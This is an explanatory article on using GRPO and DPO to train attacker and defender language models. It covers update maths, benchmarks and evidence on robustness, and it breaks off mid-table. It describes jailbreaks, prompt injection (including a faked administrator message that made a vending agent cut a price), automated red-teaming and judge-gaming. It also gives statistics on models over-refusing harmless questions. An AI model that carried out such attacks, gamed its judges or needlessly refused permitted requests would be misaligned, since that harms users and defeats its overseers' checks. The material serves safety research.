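# GRPO and DPO in adversarial training of language models: attack, defence and the evidence on robustness

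## Adversarial attacks on language models and training against them

Given an input, or prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation and draws one. Companies train the models they release to answer usefully and to refuse some requests, such as requests for working malware. An adversarial attack is an input written to make that training fail. Adversarial training, a common countermeasure, gives the model such inputs during training and rewards it for handling them well. Researchers worked on it with small image classifiers long before they applied it to chatbots, and it now can take a great deal of compute. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models, using roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 releases.

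Adversarial training needs a rule that turns judgements of a model's outputs into changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several outputs for one input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. Researchers have used both to train attacker models, which write inputs that make another model fail, and defender models, which learn to withstand those inputs while still helping with legitimate requests.

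### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. For example, a chatbot trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel will refuse a reader who asks for it outright, but may well name the murderer if asked to play a retired bookseller reminiscing about the last chapter. Users usually jailbreak models through role-play, rewording or indirection. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, separates jailbreaks from older adversarial attacks by their aim. Someone attacking an image classifier, for example, wants a wrong answer, while someone jailbreaking a language model wants an answer that breaks the rules, even if it is accurate.

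Prompt injection plants an instruction in material a model reads, to divert the model from its task. Wallace and colleagues used their attacking model against a language-model agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it chats with customers, tracks stock and sets prices. A message faked to look as if it came from a trusted administrator got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

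The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how developers build applications. They join their own instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt, then treat the reply as if a firm boundary had separated the two, but current models enforce no such boundary. SQL injection, the older attack in the post's title, inserts commands into a database through a form field. The standard remedy is to send commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so resistance has to come from training or from safeguards around the model.

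Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when the instruction is in third-party content such as a web page or an email. The defender should respond to a jailbreak by refusing or giving a safe partial answer, but it should respond to an indirect injection by ignoring the planted text and finishing the user's task, because the user did nothing wrong.

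### Red teaming, by people and by other models

Red teaming means attacking a system, usually on behalf of its maker, to find its flaws before someone else does. For language models, it began as manual work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 American crowdworkers to talk with its models and try to make them misbehave. They produced a dataset of 38,961 attacks. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Each choice produced a preference pair (two outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected), and Anthropic used these pairs to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness.

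Human red teams are slow, and they cover less than their size suggests. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Earlier the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had used a language model to write the attacks instead. One model generated questions, the target (a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot) replied, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. With only a simple prompt, the attacking model generated half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive replies.

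Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's output as the reward. Its questions now drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on variations of a single hypothetical. For training a defender, this lack of variety matters at least as much as the success rate, since a defender that repeatedly sees the same trick learns to handle only that trick. The researchers had expected something like this and penalised the attacker for drifting from its starting behaviour. The success rate above 40% came with the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

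Another family of attacks uses the target model's gradients to search for strings of characters, which don't have to be fluent. These methods need access to the model's weights and often produce gibberish. Attackers trained with GRPO or DPO mostly write ordinary prose, as Perez's did.

### The adversarial training loop

Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot that stayed the same throughout. If the results feed back into training, the procedure becomes a loop:

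1. The attacker receives a goal and writes an input meant to achieve it.
2. The defender answers. In multi-turn versions the two exchange several messages.
3. A judge, which is a model or classifier that scores or compares outputs, rates how far the answer fulfils the attacker's goal.
4. An update rule changes the attacker, the defender or both, and the loop starts again.

Updating only the attacker produces a red-teaming tool, while updating only the defender produces a model hardened against whatever that attacker can already do. Co-training updates both in the same run, so each adapts to the other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Microsoft, in which a judge gives each attack a score A between 0 and 1. The attacker's reward increases with A, and the defender's reward is 1 − A. The two take turns learning, with the other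 frozen.

Both the attacker and the defender can earn reward without doing the intended task. A defender that refuses every request gets the maximum reward against attacks, so Bullwinkel and colleagues mix in harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them helpfully. An attacker can put the forbidden material into its own message and ask only for a translation. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks, and in their prompt-injection tasks they give no reward to an attacker that edits something a real adversary could not reach.

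In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y given an input x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. Most of the methods in this literature hold the policy near the reference with a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the two distributions move apart. The quantity behind it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

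$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two agree and large when the policy favours outputs that the reference would hardly ever produce. Training then aims for a high average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the pull. Judges make mistakes, and a policy without this restraint tends to find them. It may drift into odd text that happens to score well, or into a single repeated trick like the one Perez and colleagues saw.

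Keeping a second full copy of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, can make the second copy unnecessary. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small add-on. For a weight matrix W, the add-on is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while adapters of rank 16 hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Switching the adapters off recovers the starting model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues get their reference model this way, without using extra memory.

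The judge matters as much as the update rule, because the loop optimises whatever the judge measures. It may be a general model with a scoring rubric (Bullwinkel and colleagues use GPT-4.1) or a specially trained classifier. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that labels three things separately: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The last two labels are separate because a harmless response need not be a refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a stuck computer program, a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a judge that labels only harm cannot distinguish them. People also disagree about these labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity, human annotators reached 0.72 on refusal but only 0.50 on whether a response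 was harmful.

### Attack success, over-refusal and the benchmarks

The main measure of an attack, and of a defence, is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a given harmful behaviour as the share of N test inputs for which the judge finds that behaviour in the target's output:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x'_i,\,y),$$

where x′ᵢ is the target's output for the i-th input, y is the behaviour, and c is 1 if the judge finds it there and 0 if not. Dull details move this number. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of output the target may generate could by itself change the ASR by up to 30% under the keyword-matching judges of earlier work, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments) for that reason.

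Other researchers count goals instead of attempts. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues record a success if at least one attack on a goal gets through. The two counts can differ widely, so an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of tries. For example, an attacker whose attempts each succeed 20% of the time, independently of one another, reaches 67% of its goals with five tries at each.

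A low ASR is also easy to achieve if usefulness does not matter. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested models on safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), refused 38% of these questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

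Six datasets recur in the experiments on GRPO and DPO:

- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text. Of those, 200 are "standard" ones, plain requests with no accompanying context.
- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), holds 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has 262,000 training pairs of prompt and response, about 100,000 of them direct requests and about 161,000 in jailbreak style, with harmful and harmless examples of each. Its test sets hold 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless jailbreak-style prompts.
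- DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, who collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online and paired them with questions in 13 forbidden areas.
- WildGuardTest, from Rao and colleagues, has 1,725 pairs of prompt and response, both direct and adversarial, with human labels for harm and refusal.
- XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

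HarmBench and AdvBench mostly supply goals, and the attacker must find the wording. Researchers also give HarmBench's requests to a defender unchanged, in which case a low ASR shows only that the defender refuses plain requests. DAN and the harmful half of WildJailbreak's test data contain finished attacks.

### Why a fixed set of attacks falls short

In the simplest form of adversarial training, developers collect a fixed set of attacks, write good responses and train the model on them. *WildTeaming at Scale* tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Training on direct requests alone, both harmful and harmless, cut the ASR on HarmBench's plain requests from 59.1% to 1.9%, but on WildJailbreak's jailbreak-style prompts it fell only from 71.0% to 57.5%. A model can therefore learn to refuse a plain request and still comply when the request is disguised. Adding jailbreak-style examples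 to the training data cut the ASR on the jailbreak-style prompts to 1.7%. When the harmless examples were left out, the model refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that merely looked like jailbreaks.

The 1.7% ASR is less reassuring than it seems because the test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts. On the DAN prompts, which came from elsewhere, the same model's ASR was 14.0%. This was far below the initial 66.0% but several times the rate on prompts from the training generator.

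Real attackers can also adjust. Shen and colleagues found that the November 2023 version of ChatGPT had reduced the success rate of most of the jailbreaks they had collected to below 10%. They then reworded the most effective ones. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. Whatever defence OpenAI had added seems to have depended closely on the wording of known attacks.

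Continuing to train the attacker is meant to fix this. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three attackers: a frozen model with a prompt, the same kind of model allowed to try its attacks on the defender first, and one that trained alongside the defender. The third defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust to held-out direct prompt injections. A harder test is an adaptive attack, which someone develops against the specific defence being tested.

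### Where GRPO and DPO enter

GRPO and DPO both belong to step four of the loop, but they require different information from the judge. GRPO requires a score for each output. If a defender produces eight answers to one attack, the judge scores all eight, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. DPO requires only a preference pair, which records which of two answers was better, and the basic method does not use the size of the difference.

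DPO learns directly from preferences, while GRPO learns from numerical scores, which may come from a rubric, a classifier or a program that checks whether a secret leaked. Calling both methods "preference-based", as writers sometimes do, is therefore imprecise. The scores can also come from a model trained on preferences, like the one Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic built from crowdworkers' choices. Pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one turns scores into preferences that DPO can use.

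DPO and GRPO also differ in practice. Basic DPO can train on a stored file of preference pairs without running an attacker. This saves compute, but it also exposes DPO to the problem with fixed sets unless someone keeps producing new pairs. In GRPO, the policy generates new outputs at every step, but if a defender's prompts come from a fixed list, it still trains against the same attacks.

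## How GRPO updates a model

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They adapted it from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to use fewer computing resources. GRPO raised the model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The method is not specific to mathematics, so it can also train an attacker, which receives a goal and generates different attempts at it, or a defender, which receives an attack and generates different replies.

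### PPO's value model and why GRPO drops it

Whether training should encourage an output depends on how its score compares with other scores on the same input. An attack that scores 0.6 is poor if most attacks on the same goal score 0.9, but excellent if most score 0.1. Reinforcement learning therefore usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the policy's typical score on that input, from the output's score. The difference is called the advantage. A suitable baseline makes individual training steps much less noisy without changing their average direction.

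PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns alongside the policy to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. Shao and colleagues objected that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. They also objected that it is hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, but the model has to predict it accurately at every earlier token.

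GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's mean score as the baseline. This saves memory but requires more sampling. Shao and colleagues drew 64 outputs per question. When the policy is an attacker, each extra sample also needs a reply from the defender and a verdict from the judge.

### The objective

For an input x, the policy generates G outputs y₁, …, y_G, and the judge gives them scores r₁, …, r_G. The advantage of output i is

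$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the output gets this same advantage. Training then adjusts the weights θ to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\frac{1}{G\,L_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right],$$

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in output i. The probability ratio

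$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

compares the current policy with π_old, the version that generated the outputs. It starts at 1 and moves as training changes the weights.

The clip limits how much the objective can improve from changing a token's probability. If the output did well (A > 0), raising the probability of one of its tokens improves the objective only until ρ reaches 1 + ε, and if it did badly, lowering the probability helps only until ρ reaches 1 − ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the incentive stops once the probability has changed by a fifth. The clip has an effect only when the trainer takes several steps on the same batch of outputs. Shao and colleagues took one, so ρ was still 1 and the clip had no effect. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker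 with up to 64 steps per batch, enough for the policy to become very different from the one that generated the attacks.

The last term is the KL penalty, which GRPO estimates token by token:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}-1.$$

D is zero when the policy and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 for a token whose probability has doubled since the start of training, and 0.31 for one whose probability has halved. PPO normally subtracts its KL penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts it directly in the objective, so the advantage depends only on the scores. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04. Tava used 0.005, which leaves the attacker much freer to move away from the reference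 model.

### An example with eight outputs

Suppose an attacker writes eight messages for one goal, and the judge gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{success}}=\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx+1.73,\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx-0.58.$$

The update makes the two successful messages more likely and the six failures less likely. Each success gets three times the weight of a failure, and there are three times as many failures, so the eight advantages add up to zero. (Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

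Now suppose all eight attacks fail, but a judge using a graded scale gives two of them 0.02 and the rest 0. The advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. GRPO therefore reinforces those two attacks as strongly as it would two that worked, which is useful if 0.02 reflects real progress but harmful if it is noise in the judge's scoring.

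### What sets the size of a step

With pass-or-fail scores the update has a simple form, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly. Let k of the G outputs succeed. Let sᵢ be the gradient of log π(yᵢ | x), which is the direction in weight space that makes output i more likely. Write s̄₊ for the average of these directions over the successes and s̄₋ for the average over the failures. The standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, and the advantages are (G − k)/(Gσ) for a success and −k/(Gσ) for a failure. Adding up the contributions of all the outputs gives

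$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i s_i=\frac{k(G-k)}{\sigma G^2}\,\Delta=\sigma\Delta,\qquad\text{where }\Delta=\bar s_+-\bar s_-,$$

because k(G − k)/G² is σ². The step is the group's standard deviation times the contrast between successes and failures.

Without the division by σ in the advantage formula, the step would be σ²Δ. The division removes one factor of σ, which leaves σΔ. In a group of eight outputs, σ is 0.50 if four succeed, 0.43 if two do, 0.33 if one does and zero if none does.

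The result holds for the first step on a fresh batch, and it leaves out the clip and the KL penalty. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives a matching form that keeps the clip, which is σ times the difference between the average clipped ratio of the successes and that of the failures. GRPO with pass-or-fail scores thus contrasts good outputs with bad ones, which makes it more similar to DPO than its formula suggests.

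### Groups that teach nothing

If every output in a group gets the same score, σ is zero and so is the step. (The formula for the advantage would divide zero by zero, so implementations set the advantage to zero.) With pass-or-fail scores, the share of such groups is easy to work out. Let each output succeed with probability p, independently of the others. All G succeed with probability p^G, and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. These cannot both happen, so

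$$P(\text{uninformative group})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

The table gives the result for a few success rates and group sizes.

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 4% | 72% | 52% | 7% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 0.03% | about 0 |

An attacker facing a well-trained defender starts near the top of this table. At a success rate of 4%, about half of its groups of 16 contain no successes, so it learns nothing from them, even though every attack in them had to be generated, answered and judged. The attacker needs successes to learn from, but it gets few until it improves. A defender that handles a given attack safely 96% of the time likewise learns nothing from 52% of its groups of 16, because every reply in them is safe.

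Tava's attacker went through this range during training. It wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 AdvBench goals, and a classifier marked each attack as a success or a failure. Over the first three updates, the median success rate was 4.2%, and 39% of groups provided a training signal. Over the last three, the median success rate was 40.1%, and 89% of groups provided a signal.

For those success rates, the formula predicts a larger share of informative groups than this, about 50% at the start and almost 100% at the end. The gap probably arises because the goals differ in difficulty. The formula applies to each goal separately, and because p^G + (1 − p)^G is a convex function of p, any variation in p between goals increases the share of wasted groups, even if the average stays the same. An average success rate of 40% can include some goals on which the attacker always fails and others on which it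 always succeeds.

Bay and Yearick found a similar spread in a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's solve rates. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no signal. In 64 attempts at each problem, the model never solved 4.0% of them and always solved 7.2%, and a larger group would hardly help with those.

Larger groups do help elsewhere, but the number of outputs needed rises quickly as successes get rarer. Bay and Yearick calculated that for a group's average step to reach 95% of what an unlimited group would give, the group needs 11 outputs if half of them succeed and 69 if 5% do.

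When a rare success does occur, GRPO also gives it too little credit. A single success among 16 attacks has an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87, because GRPO estimates the success rate from that group as 1 in 16. The advantage should be 4.90 if the true rate is 4%, and 9.95 if it is 1%. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, proved that this error always has the same direction when the true rate is below 1/G, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it.

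A graded judge makes exact ties rarer, which is one reason to prefer scores between 0 and 1 when training an attacker. The drawback is the sensitivity to noise shown in the eight-output example.

### Dr. GRPO: removing the length bias

The GRPO objective also divides by the length of each output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours longer outputs among failures. For example, if two failed outputs each have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a penalty of 0.0058 in a 100-token output but only 0.00145 in a 400-token one. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making failed outputs longer. Among successful outputs, the bias favours shorter ones.

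Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum output length, instead of by each output's own length. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics. Under GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Some of the growth evidently came from dividing by output length, though many people had taken it as a sign that a model was learning to reason.

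Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues object that this division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. In Bay and Yearick's terms, removing the division changes the step from σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋) to σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋). A group of 16 responses with one success then counts 23% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 48% under ordinary GRPO.

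That extra weight on hard inputs may be worth keeping when training an attacker, since it most needs to learn the goals it seldom achieves. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 inputs with realistic difficulties. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 99% with the division and 88% without it. However, each simulated input had its own single adjustable number, so learning on one input could not help or harm another, whereas in a language model it would.

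Adversarial work has so far adopted only the correction for length. Tava divides by a constant 300, the maximum number of tokens in an attack, while Bullwinkel and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the batch. Both keep the standard deviation.

### DAPO: resampling uninformative groups

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards uninformative groups. Its dynamic sampling keeps drawing new inputs until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. The full method, decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation (DAPO), also weights all tokens equally whatever the length of their output, penalises overlong outputs and drops the KL penalty.

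DAPO also raises the clip's upper limit, from 1.2 to 1.28. The clip restricts unlikely tokens far more than likely ones. Under the old limit, training stops rewarding increases in a token's probability at 0.012 if it started at 0.01, whereas a token that started at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. Yu and colleagues had seen their policy's outputs become nearly identical, and the higher limit made them more varied.

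The DAPO paper reports results on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Plain GRPO reached 30%, and adding DAPO's changes one at a time raised this to 50%. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain. Because the changes were added in only one order, it's hard to know how much dynamic sampling would have contributed alone.

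Resampling takes a lot of compute when successes are rare. If every goal had a success rate of 4%, an attacker with groups of 16 would have to generate about 2.1 groups for each one it kept. At 1% it would need 6.7, and at 0.1% about 63. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) tried a version of DAPO on a safety-classification task in which many outputs scored zero. The filter repeatedly rejected whole batches, resampling used up the permitted generation steps, and training ended early. Plain GRPO did not have this problem, although the DAPO model still performed competitively. Tava uses a safeguard that takes less compute, skipping an update if fewer than 64 attacks have a non-zero advantage. In three runs it never skipped one.

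*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that filtering also changes which inputs the policy learns from. With a fixed group size, the hardest inputs are among the most likely to produce uniform groups, so DAPO tends to discard them and concentrate on inputs of medium difficulty. With this method, an attacker would get little training on the goals that the defender guards best. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes varying the number of samples per input instead.

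*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a further objection, that on hard inputs the policy learns mainly to avoid the failures it has seen. Filtering divides the average advantage of successes by 1 − p^(G−1), and that of failures by 1 − (1 − p)^(G−1). With p = 4% and G = 16, the average for successes hardly changes, while the average for failures becomes about 2.2 times as large. This is because ordinary GRPO's average includes many failures with an advantage of zero, which the filter removes. Within any one mixed group, however, the advantages still add up to zero, so the total push towards successes equals the total push away from failures. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Gan and colleagues doubled the advantage of successes on inputs where fewer than half the outputs succeeded. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about five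 percentage points higher than with the best of the other GRPO variants they tried.

Yu and colleagues' reason for dropping the KL penalty applies poorly to adversarial training. They wanted the model to move far from its starting point, and their reward came from checking a numerical answer against the correct one, which is hard to exploit. The judges used in adversarial training are easier to exploit, and Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the penalty, as does Tava.

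### GDPO: several rewards at once

Attackers and defenders often have more than one reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues score an attacker on how far the defender's reply fulfils the goal, and separately on the attack itself, including whether it follows the assigned strategy. The obvious way to combine such rewards is to apply GRPO to their sum, which gives little influence to a reward that varies little within the group.

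Suppose an attacker writes four attacks early in training. Two follow the strategy perfectly and two ignore it, so the strategy scores are 1 or 0. None of the attacks fully works, but two get a partial answer, and the judge gives each of those 0.2 for success.

| Attack | Strategy | Success | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Normalised separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.18 | +2 |
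| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.78 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.78 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.18 | −2 |

If the scores are simply added, attack 3 gets a clear push upwards although it achieved nothing, and attack 2 gets an equal push downwards although it made some progress. The strategy score has five times as much influence as the success score because it varies five times as much.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, which normalises each reward separately within the group before adding the rewards together. In the example, both rewards become +1 or −1 and have equal influence, as the last column shows. The method then normalises the totals across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not make the steps larger.

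Bullwinkel and colleagues use GDPO to train both the attacker and the defender. Each group contains only one kind of request, so the defender's rewards for resisting attacks and for helping with harmless requests never apply in the same group. GDPO's main remaining effect on the defender is therefore to normalise across the batch.

The evidence for GDPO comes from tasks outside safety. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, produced 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct formatting. Dropping the division is therefore risky when there are several rewards.

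Equal influence can also be a drawback. If the success scores in the example had been 0.002 instead of 0.2, GDPO would have given them just as much weight. If all four attacks had scored zero for success, only the strategy score would have affected the update. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem in mathematics training. When every answer in a group is wrong, a secondary reward for brevity determines the update, and the policy learns to give short wrong answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the same effect useful early in training, because the score for the attack itself gives the attacker something to learn from before its attacks start to work.

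Changing the weights of the rewards may not fix such an imbalance. In Liu, Dong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the model learned to keep its answers short well before it learned to get them right, and reducing the weight on length to a half made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. An attacker trained under a similar rule would receive its strategy reward only when an attack succeeded, so it would again learn nothing from a group of failed attacks.

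## How DPO updates a model, and how it differs from GRPO

GRPO needs a score for every output, but often the only evidence about quality is a comparison, such as a crowdworker's choice between two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to learn from comparisons, developers train a reward model to predict the choices, then train the policy with PPO to earn a high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss computed directly on the pairs of replies. On sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

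### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the usual goal of a high reward with a KL penalty. For each input x, the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

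where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π = π\*.

For example, suppose a defender can only comply with an attack or refuse it, and the reference model complies 90% of the time. A refusal earns a reward of 1 and compliance earns 0. The best policy refuses 23% of the time with β = 1 and 99.96% of the time with β = 0.1.

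Real models have far too many possible outputs for anyone to compute Z(x), so the solution is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by bringing in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each output has a reward and that the chance of a judge preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\Lambda\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \Lambda(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

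Here y_w is the preferred output (the winner) and y_l the rejected one. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Both outputs answer the same input, so β log Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin,

$$m=\beta\,\big[v(y_w)-v(y_l)\big],\qquad v(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

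and the DPO loss for one pair is the negative log-probability of the judge's choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\Lambda(m).$$

This loss is easy to compute because it needs only the probabilities that two models give to two known texts. The policy also serves as a reward model, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) as its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus a term that depends only on the input. This term changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so using the implicit reward loses no generality.

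### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\Lambda(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Training steps against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred output up and that of the rejected output down. The weight Λ(−m) is the probability of the wrong ordering under the implicit reward. It is close to 1 when that reward is much higher for the rejected output, and close to 0 when it is much higher for the preferred one.

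If β = 0.1 and training has brought the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) to +2 for the preferred output and −3 for the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The loss is then about 0.47 and the weight about 0.38. The table compares this with other cases.

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
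| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| +12 | −10 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

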